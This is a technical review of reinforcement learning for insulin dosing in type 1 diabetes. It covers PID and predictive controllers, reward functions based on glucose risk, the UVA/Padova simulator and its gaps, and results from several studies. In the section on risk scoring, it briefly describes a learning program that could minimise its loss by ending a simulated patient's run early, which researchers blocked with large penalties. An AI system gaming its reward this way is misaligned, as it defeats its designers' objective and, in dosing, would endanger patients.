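# Offline reinforcement learning for insulin dosing: what clinical and simulation studies have shown, and their limits

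## Insulin dosing as a sequence of decisions

Researchers use offline reinforcement learning to look for better insulin doses for people with diabetes by learning from records of past doses and their results. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with sequences of decisions. A program scores the outcome of each decision with a number, called the reward, and searches for the rule that collects the most reward over time. "Offline" means that the program learns only from existing records and doesn't try new doses on patients while it learns. Most of this research concerns type 1 diabetes, where it focuses more on the slow background dose of insulin than on the doses people take with meals.

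In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and limits how much the liver releases. Without beta cells, a person has to take insulin for life. McGill, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) report in *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* that 40.1 million Americans had some form of diabetes in 2023, of whom roughly 5 to 10% have type 1.

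Basal insulin holds glucose steady between meals and overnight, and is given as a long-acting injection or a slow infusion from a pump. Bolus insulin is a single larger dose taken for a meal or to lower high glucose. To size a meal bolus, a person estimates the grams of carbohydrate in the meal and divides by a personal ratio, the grams that one unit of insulin covers. At 10 grams per unit, a 60-gram meal calls for 6 units. The carbohydrate estimate and the ratio are both rough. The dose should also be timed so that the insulin peaks at about the time glucose from the meal reaches the blood.

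Too much insulin usually does harm much faster than too little. It drives glucose low, which can lead to coma or death (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*), and a large dose taken without a meal can do this within minutes to hours. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and most of that damage builds up over years in the small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. A near-total lack of insulin is the exception, since it can cause ketoacidosis, which is an emergency. The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* cites three trials as the basis for keeping long-run glucose down, including the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which found fewer of these small-vessel complications in people with lower average glucose.

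There is good reason to lower glucose, but a more urgent reason not to lower it too far. An ordinary pump makes this harder because it can only add insulin, and nobody can remove a dose once it is under the skin. Almost the only responses to an overdose are to stop the pump and wait, and for the patient to eat sugar.

### The hybrid closed loop

A hybrid closed loop automates basal insulin dosing. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin, estimates glucose every few minutes. A control algorithm converts the readings into a dose, and a pump delivers it. The loop is "hybrid" because the user still announces meals and takes a bolus for them. The review *Closed-loop therapy* lists six clinically approved systems, which adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Users of one of them, the iLet, don't have to count carbohydrates but must still announce meals.

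Many of these systems use a PID controller (short for proportional, integral, derivative), a standard rule from control engineering. With g for glucose and P, I and D for three constants that somebody has to set, the rule is:

dose = P·(g now − target) + I·(sum of all past values of g − target) + D·(g now − g at the last reading)

The P term responds to how far glucose is from the target, the I term to how long it has been off target, and the D term to how fast it is moving. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) reverses the order of subtraction in the P term, which makes sense only if P is negative. The MiniMed 670G became the first approved automated system in September 2016. It runs a PID algorithm with an added correction for insulin already delivered. It adjusts insulin every five minutes to move glucose towards a preset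 target, such as 120 mg/dl, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*.

PID is simple and easy to inspect, but *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains that it can respond only after glucose has left the target. After a meal, glucose rises quickly, the error sum grows, and the controller keeps adding insulin while most of the earlier insulin has yet to act. Emerson and colleagues note that PID algorithms tend to overdose after meals for this sort of reason.

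A model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the patient to predict glucose over the next few hours for different series of doses, then picks the series that best meets its objective. It gives only the first dose, waits for a new reading and repeats the calculation. Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2008) tested one on 100 simulated patients in *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, using half-hour steps and a four-hour forecast. With correct meal announcements, glucose never fell below 90 mg/dl once the controller had settled in. Results were only marginally worse when meals were up to 40% larger or smaller than announced, but clearly worse without any announcements. CamAPS FX, a commercial controller of this type, adjusts insulin delivery every 8 to 12 minutes (*Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin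 lispro*).

These controllers already work well, which makes them hard for a new method to beat. In the iDCL trial, automated delivery raised the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl from 61% to 71% over six months. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* cites this result in arguing that automation should be the default. A meta-analysis, *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, pooled 33 comparisons and found that time in range was about 12.6 percentage points higher than with conventional insulin therapy and time with low glucose was about 1.1 points lower, though results varied widely between trials.

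The case for trying reinforcement learning anyway rests on the limitations of current controllers. Emerson and colleagues argue that PID controllers cannot easily account for exercise or the time of day, and that predictive controllers usually rely on linear or otherwise simplified models of the body, whose behavior is complex and nonlinear. Fox and colleagues also hope that a learning system could pick up a person's meal habits and respond sooner.

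### State, dose, reward, next state

Reinforcement learning treats dosing as a Markov decision process. The state describes the patient at one moment. The pump delivers a dose, called the action in the general theory, and the reward is a number that scores the result. The patient then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the dose. This repeats after each decision interval, which is the time between dosing decisions and may be three minutes in one study and a day in another. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a dose, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

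That sum usually discounts future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number just below 1. Fox and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with five-minute steps, so a reward four hours away keeps 62% of its weight and one a day away keeps about 6%. This is long enough to cover the action of a dose but far too short to cover kidney disease twenty years later, so the slow harm of high glucose can enter the calculation only through the score the designer gives each high reading.

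The Markov property requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and a glucose reading alone is far from enough. Two people with the same reading of 120 mg/dl need different treatment if one took a large bolus an hour ago and has not eaten, while the other took no bolus.

For this reason most authors describe dosing as a *partially observable* process, in which the controller has only incomplete information about the true state. Sensor readings are noisy, and glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood. Sleeping on the sensor can also cause a falsely low reading. The controller has no information about food that the user has not announced. Insulin from earlier doses keeps working for hours, and no sensor measures it.

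The usual remedy is to add history to the state. Fox and colleagues used the past four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses at five-minute resolution, 96 numbers in all, and left meals out on purpose to see whether the program could do without announcements. Emerson and colleagues compressed the same four hours into eleven numbers: nine glucose readings half an hour apart, an estimate of carbohydrate still being absorbed, and an estimate of insulin still active, which clinicians call insulin on board. Their formula for the last of these is:

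insulin on board at time t = Σ (1 − k/(N + 1)) · [bolus(t − k) + basal(t − k)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, N

Here k is the number of steps back in time, and N is the number of steps in four hours, about 80 at their three-minute interval. Each dose's weight falls linearly from full to zero over those four hours. A 6-unit bolus counts as 4.5 units after one hour, 3 units after two and nothing after four. A steady basal infusion of 1 unit an hour contributes about 2 units at all times, because the 4 units delivered over the past four hours have an average weight of one half.

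Insulin takes time to start working, peaks and then tails off, so its effect does not fade in a straight line. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) replaced the line with an exponential decay, the form that the open-source controller Loop uses. Either version gives the policy a rough estimate of how much the insulin already given will still lower glucose, which is probably the most important input besides the glucose reading itself. The estimate contains no information about exercise, illness or stress.

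### Learning what a dose is worth

Many of the methods in this field estimate a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected sum of future rewards if the patient is in state s, receives dose a now, and follows the policy from then on. Given a good Q-function the policy is easy: in each state, choose the dose with the highest Q. The basic Q-learning update improves the estimate a little with every observed step:

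Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all doses a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how much one observation changes the estimate.

Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dl, the pump gives 1 unit, and the current estimate for that pair is −60. Rewards in these studies are mostly negative, so values closer to zero are better. Let the reward at 180 be −3.5, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Glucose drifts down towards the target, and the best dose in the next state has a value of −40. The new evidence is −3.5 + 0.99 × (−40) = −43.1. The updated estimate is 0.9 × (−60) + 0.1 × (−43.1) = −58.3, so the dose now looks slightly better.

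If the same unit of insulin is instead given while an earlier bolus is still acting, glucose drops fast, and even the best dose in the next state is worth only −200. The immediate reward is still −3.5, because glucose was 180 when the decision was made. But the new evidence is −201.5, and the estimate falls to −74.2. Over many such steps, the penalty for a low propagates back to the dose that caused it, possibly hours earlier. The calculation can distinguish the two cases only if the state includes insulin on board. Otherwise both update the same entry, and the estimate settles somewhere between their values.

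Online and offline reinforcement learning differ in where the steps come from. In online learning, the program chooses a dose, observes the effect and adjusts, so it chooses many bad doses early in training. This does no harm if the patient is simulated. In offline learning, the program receives a fixed record of doses chosen by a patient, a doctor or an existing controller (known as the behaviour policy), and it gives no new doses while it learns. This removes the danger of experimenting on people, but the program cannot check its guesses about doses that the record does not contain, a problem called distributional shift. A policy trained safely may still be unsafe to use, and few groups have tested theirs prospectively in people. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 offline studies from across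 healthcare and found that three had done so, while 45 had relied entirely on historical data.

### Scoring a glucose reading

Everything in the update depends on the reward, and somebody has to write it down. Several of the main studies use the negative of the Magni risk function, which converts a glucose value g in mg/dl into a risk score:

risk(g) = 10·(3.5506·(ln(g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The score is zero at about 139 mg/dl and rises on either side, much more steeply at low glucose. Boris Kovatchev's older curve, described in the review *Diabetes Technology*, has the same mathematical form with different constants and is zero at 112.5 mg/dl. The table gives both, with Kovatchev's written in the usual way as 10·(1.509·(ln(g)^1.084 − 5.381))².

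| Glucose (mg/dl) | Magni risk | Kovatchev risk |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 48 | 18.5 |
| 70 | 25 | 7.8 |
| 180 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| 280 | 25 | 29 |

On the Magni scale, a reading of 70 mg/dl, at the lower edge of the healthy range, carries the same penalty as a reading of 280. One reading at 54 carries the same penalty as about fourteen at 180. This fits the clinical judgement that Patek, Breton and colleagues describe, in which 40 mg/dl below a nominal 110 is a serious risk and 40 above it is of little concern. The Kovatchev curve penalises lows less, scoring 70 and 180 nearly equally and 280 as worse than 54. A policy trained on one curve will therefore make trade-offs that a policy trained on the other would avoid, and "risk" figures from different papers can't be compared without knowing which curve each paper used. The name a paper gives its curve doesn't reliably identify it. Frost and colleagues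 refer to the Magni risk index, but their formula uses Kovatchev's exponent and offset, and they shift the result so that the reward is positive between 70 and 180 mg/dl and negative outside that range.

Anyone rebuilding these experiments should also check the first constant in the risk function. Fox's 2020 University of Michigan thesis, *Machine Learning for Physiological Time Series*, gives it as 3.35506, as does the paper by Fox and colleagues from the same year. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* repeats the figure. But Fox also states that the risk is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dl, which is true with 3.5506; the misprinted value gives 22.3. That error alone would lower every score by only about a tenth. The brackets in the thesis cause a larger error because they apply the constant before the subtraction. Read literally, the thesis formula gives a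 risk of 553 at 70 mg/dl and 1,087 at 280, so it would penalize high glucose more than low.

When the reward is never positive and a simulated run ends at an extreme glucose value, the program can keep its total loss small by killing the virtual patient early. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for any glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dl, and Emerson and colleagues did the same. This penalty is far larger than any total the risk function can produce. With γ at 0.99, an endless run of readings at 54 mg/dl would add up to about 4,800.

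### Time in range and time below range

Doctors judge treatment by time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl, and time below range, the share below 70, rather than by Magni risk. An international consensus in 2019, which *Time in range* summarises, set targets for most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes of more than 70% in range (about 17 hours a day), less than 4% below 70 (about 58 minutes), and less than 1% below 54 (about 14 minutes). McGill and colleagues list the same figures as the current goals of the two main American diabetes bodies. For frail patients, the consensus relaxed the time-in-range target to 50% and tightened the limit on time below 70 to 1%.

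Time in range and time below range have to be read together, since a more aggressive policy can often increase time in range but cause more lows. Neither measure reflects how far glucose is out of range: an hour at 65 and an hour at 45 add the same amount to time below range, which is why there is a separate limit at 54. This also makes time in range a poor reward to learn from, because lowering glucose from 300 to 200 earns no credit. Fox and colleagues tried it as a reward, along with distance from a target value, and found that the Magni function worked best and led to less low glucose.

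## The simulated patients and what they leave out

Most reinforcement-learning studies of insulin dosing train or test their programs on simulated patients, usually those of the UVA/Padova simulator. The simulator, built by the universities of Virginia and Padova, is a set of equations that calculate a patient's glucose levels over time from meals and insulin doses. In 2008 it became the first computer model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted in place of animal tests for certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms.

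Simulated patients let a program learn by trial and error without harming anyone, even if it repeatedly gives fatal overdoses. Simulation is also fast. *Diabetes Technology* reports that 24 hours of closed-loop control takes under 2 seconds to compute. Emerson and colleagues evaluated their policies over 41,660 virtual days, more than 114 years, which at that speed would take about 23 hours. In offline learning, researchers can also test the finished policy by running it on simulated patients, so they don't have to estimate its performance from old records.

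Unlike a clinical trial, a simulator can also replay the same day under two controllers, with identical meals and sensor noise, so any difference in glucose comes from the controllers. Researchers can also see quantities that nobody can measure in a patient at home, such as the insulin still under the skin. Fox used this to run "oracle" controllers that received the simulator's full state, as a benchmark for controllers that had to work from sensor readings.

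Simulation results are only as reliable as the equations used to model the patients. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out bad designs. A policy that fails on virtual patients is probably bad, but success on them is much weaker evidence that a policy will work in people.

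### How the equations work

The model divides the body into compartments, each a store of glucose or insulin with flows in and out. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) gives the full set of equations.

In the simulated patients, food passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut into the blood. The stomach empties quickly just after a meal, slows down, and speeds up again when little food is left. The amount of carbohydrate is the only property of the meal that the equations include.

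Glucose has two compartments, one for the blood and fast-exchanging tissues and one for slower tissues such as muscle. For the blood:

change in blood glucose = liver output + absorption from the gut − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − flow into the slow tissues + flow back

Use by the brain and red blood cells is constant. Liver output falls as glucose and insulin rise. In the slow tissues, glucose use depends on insulin:

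use = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

Here Gt is the glucose in those tissues, X is the delayed action of insulin, and the other symbols are constants specific to each patient. Vmx sets how strongly the tissues respond to insulin. Because of the fraction, glucose use levels off when glucose is very high.

Insulin from the pump takes a slow route to the blood, which the model represents with two stores under the skin:

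change in store 1 = infusion − (kd + ka1) · store 1

change in store 2 = kd · store 1 − ka2 · store 2

The first store holds insulin molecules that are still clumped together. Some of this insulin goes straight into the blood at rate ka1. The rest breaks up into single molecules, moves to the second store at rate kd, and enters the blood from there at rate ka2. Two more compartments represent insulin in the liver and the blood.

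The 2008 model tracks 13 changing quantities: three for food, two for glucose, two for insulin under the skin, two for insulin in the liver and blood, three for the delayed effects of insulin, and one for glucose under the skin, where the sensor sits. Together they make up the virtual patient's true state, but a controller normally receives only a noisy version of one of them.

Virtual patients differ in the values of their constants, and *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* lists 36 per patient. The developers drew these values at random from a joint distribution, which preserves the correlations between them. Visentin (2016), in *IN SILICO TESTING OF ARTIFICIAL PANCREAS AND NEW TYPE 1 DIABETES TREATMENTS*, explains that the distribution came from 204 people without diabetes, because only they had undergone the tracer studies needed to measure the separate flows of glucose. To simulate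 patients with type 1 diabetes, the developers kept the spread and correlations but changed some of the averages, for instance by raising the liver's resting glucose output. They then made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin and the virtual adolescents less sensitive.

### What the regulator accepted and what researchers run

The FDA's acceptance of the simulator is narrower than many papers suggest. It covers testing before human trials but does not replace them. Dalla Man and colleagues, who include the simulator's makers, also say the FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. Users can simulate several meals, but each simulated patient's parameters stay fixed, so the results "would not be realistic". Reinforcement learning studies routinely simulate much more than one meal. Fox, for example, scored his controllers on ten-day runs.

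Most of these studies don't use the original software. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, rewrote the 2008 version as an open-source package called simglucose, "for research purpose only". It has 30 virtual patients (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults), while the full simulator has 300. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* chose an open-source Python version because the proprietary one only accepts algorithms built as a block in MATLAB's Simulink.

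The licensed product, T1DMS 3.2, is not much larger. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* reports that it too has 30 patients by default, while *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* counts 33, perhaps because it includes an average patient for each age group. The important difference is that T1DMS 3.2 uses the 2013 equations. These add glucagon, the hormone that makes the liver release glucose when levels fall, and make insulin act more strongly once glucose drops below its resting level. SmartCGMS, another simulation package, imitates simglucose by running the 2013 model with the liver's response to glucagon set to zero. This only approximates the 2008 model, because the stronger insulin action remains.

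Researchers were still using the older equations in 2026. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, published that January, used simglucose and cited the FDA's approval as evidence that the simulator was clinically reliable. But the FDA accepted the original simulator, ten years before Xie rewrote it as simglucose. Frost and colleagues customised another 30-patient implementation, training on 18 patients, tuning on 6 and testing on the other 6. This is better than testing on the training patients, but the test patients still follow the same equations and differ only in their constants.

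### Building a simulated day

A simulated day starts with a meal schedule. For each meal, the researcher sets a distribution of times and a distribution of sizes, and the program draws from both. If breakfast times follow a bell curve around 7:00 and sizes follow one around 45 grams of carbohydrate, the program might draw a 50-gram breakfast at 7:40. A random seed fixes all the draws and the sensor noise, so researchers can test two controllers on the same simulated day.

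In a hybrid set-up, the virtual patient then takes a meal bolus. The usual formula is:

bolus = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

CR is the patient's carbohydrate ratio, and CF is the correction factor, the drop in glucose that one unit produces. Dalla Man and colleagues found each patient's CR by simulating a 50-gram meal and searching for a suitable bolus. Glucose had to be between 85% and 110% of its starting level after three hours, stay above 90 mg/dl throughout, and peak 40 to 80 mg/dl above the start. They set CF to 1,700 divided by total daily insulin. The average virtual adult weighs about 70 kg and uses 0.61 units per kg, or roughly 42.5 units a day, which gives a CF of 40. With the average CR of 15.9, the dose for a 50-gram breakfast at 160 mg/dl and a target of 120 is 3.1 units for the meal plus 1.0 for the correction, or 4.1 units.

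This makes the virtual patient's boluses unrealistically accurate. Its CR is correct by construction, and its carbohydrate count is exact unless the researcher adds an error. Real patients' ratios are much less accurate. When Visentin matched real patients to virtual ones with similar glucose curves, their ratios differed by 67% on average, and many of the real patients with the largest differences would have done better with the virtual patient's ratio. Exact boluses make any policy that controls only basal insulin look better than it should, because the boluses already handle the hardest part of dosing. They also improve the results of the standard treatment used as a baseline, which can hide the benefit of a policy that doses for meals itself.

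In the last step, the software simulates the sensor by adding the errors of a chosen device to the model's value for glucose under the skin. Emerson and colleagues used the simulator's default of one reading every three minutes, while real systems take a reading every 1 to 15 minutes.

A simulated meal schedule that is more regular than real life will exaggerate the advantage of a learned policy, which can anticipate meals whereas a PID controller cannot. Fox varied the schedule's regularity for one virtual adult over 300 ten-day runs. When mealtimes became almost fixed, the median risk score fell from 9.66 to 8.53 under PID and from 8.33 to 6.36 under the learned policy. Camerlingo, Vettoretti and Sparacino (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Meal Amount and Timing Variability*, developed more careful meal models for the Type 1 Diabetes Patient Decision Simulator, which adds patients' own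 behaviour to the UVA/Padova equations.

### Simulated against real glucose

In the most direct check, Visentin used 96 post-meal glucose curves from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who had each eaten dinner and breakfast in hospital on two occasions. For each curve, he gave all 100 virtual adults the same carbohydrate and insulin at the same times, and kept the one whose glucose fitted best.

| | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
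|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dl) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
| Time above 180 mg/dl | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Number of low-glucose events | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Clinically acceptable match at low glucose | – | 86.4% | 40.7% |

At normal and high glucose, more than 99% of values from both versions were acceptable. At low glucose, the 2008 version produced about half as many lows as the patients had, and less than two-thirds of their time below range. The 2013 version produced about one and a half times the patients' time below range. Most of the learning studies use the 2008 equations, which understate lows, so a time below range of 2% in simglucose could well mean more than that in patients on the same doses.

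Even these figures overstate the simulator's accuracy, because each real curve was compared with the best match among 100 virtual patients, picked after the fact. A good match shows that the virtual population contains someone who resembles that curve, but not that a virtual patient chosen in advance would predict what happens to a particular person. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and breakfast curves of the same real patient.

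Visentin next fitted the 2013 model to 47 patients over three stays of 23 hours each. The model described their glucose well, and the fitted constants resembled those in the simulator, which gives some support for the borrowed distribution. But he had to let food absorption and insulin sensitivity vary from meal to meal. A harder test would be to model one person and check the model against records not used to fit it. *DiabAgent* (2026), which tests an AI agent in a simulator called DiabetSim, proposes this as future work and accepts that the gap between simulated and real physiology limits how far its results apply to patients.

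### What is missing

**Changing insulin sensitivity.** *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A policy can therefore learn one response and keep using it. Fixed controllers also benefit, because settings tuned once stay right. Adaptive methods are at a disadvantage because they have no changes to adapt to. When Visentin added daily variation, based on tracer measurements in 20 patients, and simulated a month, an adaptive controller did better than a non-adaptive one.

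This gap has closed, at least in the research version of the simulator. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, added insulin sensitivity that varies over the day, the rise in glucose that many people have before dawn, and new models of sensor error, none of which are in Simglucose. They describe the updated simulator as valid for a single day, up from a single meal.

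**Illness and stress** can both raise the need for insulin, and an infection can do so for days. Emerson and colleagues note that almost no simulator includes them, and the 2018 upgrade doesn't list them either. A policy trained without them has no examples of a patient whose usual dose is suddenly not enough. It might underdose throughout an illness or, if it adapts, keep giving the higher dose after recovery, and its simulated score can't reflect either failure.

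The simulator's equations leave out fat and protein. A fatty meal can raise glucose late and for many hours, so a bolus that suits 60 grams of carbohydrate in the simulator may act too early for the same amount of carbohydrate from pizza, causing low glucose followed by high glucose. The simulator therefore probably overstates how well policies work when they respond to rising glucose with large, early doses.

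People with diabetes usually eat sugar when they feel low or their sensor sounds an alarm, but a virtual patient does so only if the researcher programs it. Without that rule, simulated lows last longer and go deeper than in real life, which makes an aggressive dosing policy look worse than it is. The simulation also leaves out the high glucose that often follows when people eat too much to treat a low, which makes the policy look better than it is. This alone makes it risky to compare simulated time below range with clinical trial figures. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a simulator of type 1 and type 2 diabetes, in which the program recommends boluses and meals to a patient who may or may not comply.

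### Adding exercise

Exercise may be the most serious omission. Working muscles take up glucose, so a basal dose that is safe at rest can cause hypoglycaemia during exercise. A policy that holds glucose at 85 mg/dl all afternoon would score well in simglucose but leave a real person little margin for cycling home. Policies that use heart rate or movement data are also at a disadvantage, since those signals would carry no information in the simulator.

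*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* confirms that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model physical activity, and uses one from Oregon Health & Science University that does. Resalat and colleagues introduced that simulator in 2019 in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. They generated virtual patients from data on 20 people who ate and exercised, then checked them by comparing time in range between those same 20 people and their virtual twins, so the check was not independent. Deichmann, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity*, offer another model, in which the effect of exercise depends on its duration and intensity.

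Most reinforcement learning studies have not used these models. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists a virtual population that includes exercise as one of the available tools. Hettiarachchi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems to Automate Treatment in Type 1 Diabetes*, names exercise and stress among the disturbances that make glucose hard to control, but tested his algorithm on the open-source 2008 model.

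An exception is Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, who fitted an exercise model by Roy and Parker to real patients. It is far simpler than UVA/Padova, with six changing quantities. Three describe ordinary control: insulin in the blood, its delayed action, and glucose. The other three describe what exercise does:

- The liver releases extra glucose, which raises blood glucose.
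- The muscles take up extra glucose, which lowers it.
- The body clears insulin from the blood faster, which weakens insulin's effect and so tends to raise glucose.

All three follow the same pattern. For muscle uptake:

change in uptake = a3 · intensity − a4 · uptake

Uptake rises during exercise towards a3/a4 times the intensity, then declines at a rate set by a4 once the person stops. Whether glucose falls overall depends on the balance between the three effects, which in turn depends on constants that differ from person to person.

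Exercise intensity is the percentage of maximum oxygen uptake a person is using, minus a resting value of 8. Deng and colleagues estimated it from wristband readings as 0.888 × heart rate − 71.91 − 8, with negative results set to zero. The estimate is about 0 at 90 beats a minute, 27 at 120 and 53 at 150. The formula would also count a heart rate of 120 from fright or fever as exercise, although stress and illness tend to raise glucose.

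Deng and colleagues also dropped a term from the original model that reduces the liver's glucose output when long exercise uses up its stores, because the people in their data did only light, occasional activity. During a long run, the shortened model would overstate the liver's output and could miss an episode of low blood glucose. The exercise terms also leave out the increase in insulin sensitivity that follows exercise, which can cause low blood glucose in the middle of the night after an active afternoon.

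## Learning by trial and error on simulated patients

Studies of online reinforcement learning on simulated patients differ mainly in how much control the program has over dosing. They range from programs that adjust a patient's settings by a few per cent once a day to programs that choose every dose, at five-minute intervals, without data on mealtimes.

### Adjusting two settings once a day

*Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine* (Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou, 2016) takes the cautious approach of adjusting only the basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio, which ordinary rules then turn into doses. Its program uses an actor-critic method, which has two parts. The actor holds the policy, here a rule for changing the settings. The critic estimates the future penalties from following that policy, and the actor shifts the policy in the direction that should reduce them.

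At the end of each day, the program reduces the glucose record to two numbers between 0 and 1. H reflects how far the high readings were above 180 mg/dl on average, and L how far the low readings were below 70. The day's cost is a weighted sum of the two. (The text gives L ten times the weight of H, but the paper's list of parameters gives them equal weights.) The basal rate for the next day then changes by:

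relative change = ½ · (θ₁·H + θ₂·L) + ½ · (safety rule) + random noise

The program learns θ₁ and θ₂, but the safety rule is fixed. The rule raises the basal rate by up to 10% after a day with highs and no lows, and cuts it by up to 10% after any day with lows. At half weight, it moves the rate by at most 5%. The noise lets the program try slightly different settings, and it shrinks as H and L approach zero, so the program experiments less once control is good. The carbohydrate ratio is adjusted the same way. Training starts from the doctor's settings, so the patient never goes through a period of random dosing.

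Each trial lasted 14 days, with four on the standard settings, five for learning and five for scoring. The simulated patients misjudged their carbohydrates by up to 50% and announced meals half an hour ahead. In the harder version, insulin sensitivity dropped by a quarter early each morning and, as a crude simulation of exercise, rose by up to a third on three evenings a week. The table compares the standard and learned settings in the harder version for 28 simulated patients.

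| | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dl | Time above 180 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.4% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 0.1% | 2.4% → 5.0% |
| Adolescents | 82.7% → 77.8% | 4.9% → 1.4% | 12.4% → 20.8% |
| Children | 75.8% → 77.4% | 19.5% → 1.4% | 4.6% → 21.2% |

The program mostly reduced time with low glucose but increased time with high glucose. That tradeoff was good for the children, who spent nearly a fifth of their time low on the standard settings, but the adolescents' time in range fell by five percentage points. None of the six experiments tested the safety rule without the learned part, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from learning.

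In a larger test on 100 virtual adults, time in range was 93.0% and time below range was 0.27%. These figures exclude two adults whose glucose had already dropped below 40 mg/dl on the standard settings. The smaller test also excluded two virtual children whose glucose swung too widely. Real patients like these four are among those who most need a better controller.

### Choosing every dose

Fox and colleagues gave their program control of all insulin, basal and bolus, every five minutes. They used soft actor-critic, in which neural networks play both parts. For each state, the actor network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve of possible doses, and during training the program draws a dose at random from that curve. The critic network estimates the Q-function, with an update much like the one in Q-learning. "Soft" refers to an extra term in the objective:

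objective = expected sum of [reward + α · entropy of the dose curve]

Entropy is higher when the curve is wider. The entropy term discourages the policy from settling on one dose before the critic's estimates clearly support it. The constant α sets the weight of this term. In testing, the program gives the dose at the centre of the curve.

The researchers had first tried Q-learning with a fixed list of doses. They found no practical list that covered both the tiny doses suited to most of the day and the large ones suited to meals, and trying large doses at the wrong time was dangerous.

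Both networks are recurrent, which means they read the past four hours of glucose and insulin one step at a time and carry forward a running summary. This suits the task because the program can't observe events such as meals and has to infer them from the record.

How the actor's output is converted into a dose also matters. The output ranges from −1 to 1, where anything below zero means no insulin and 1 means 43.2 times the patient's basal rate, which the researchers describe as roughly a normal meal bolus. Because half the range means no insulin, the program can easily learn to dose cautiously. When the researchers removed the negative half for one virtual child, catastrophic failures (glucose below 5 mg/dl) rose from none to 6.6% of test runs.

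Training took 300 rounds of 20 simulated days for each of the 30 patients in simglucose. The researchers repeated the training three times per patient and tested each trained policy for 1,000 days, for a total of 90,000 test days per method. The table gives medians over ten-day runs, with risk on the Magni scale.

| Controller | Meals announced | Risk | Time in range | Time below range | Time above range |
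|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Learned policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
| Fixed basal-bolus rule | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 23.9% |
| PID with meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| Learned policy with meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

The learned policy had lower risk both with and without meal announcements, but time in range differed by only about half a percentage point with announcements and about one point without them. The policy lowered risk by avoiding low glucose, which the Magni curve penalizes heavily, but it produced slightly more high glucose.

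The paper's best-known result is a fall in median risk from 8.34 with a fixed basal-bolus rule to 4.24 with the version of the method that uses meal announcements. This result is easy to misread because the introduction presents the method as one that works without announcements. Without them, median risk falls to 6.50, a reduction of 22% rather than nearly 50%.

According to the abstract, total time with low glucose also fell, from 4,610 days to 6. The figure of 6 days can't be right if it covers the same 90,000 days and uses the usual limit of 70 mg/dl. By the paper's quartiles, glucose was low for at least 0.9% of the time in a quarter of the runs with the learned policy and meal boluses, and those runs alone account for about 200 days of low glucose.

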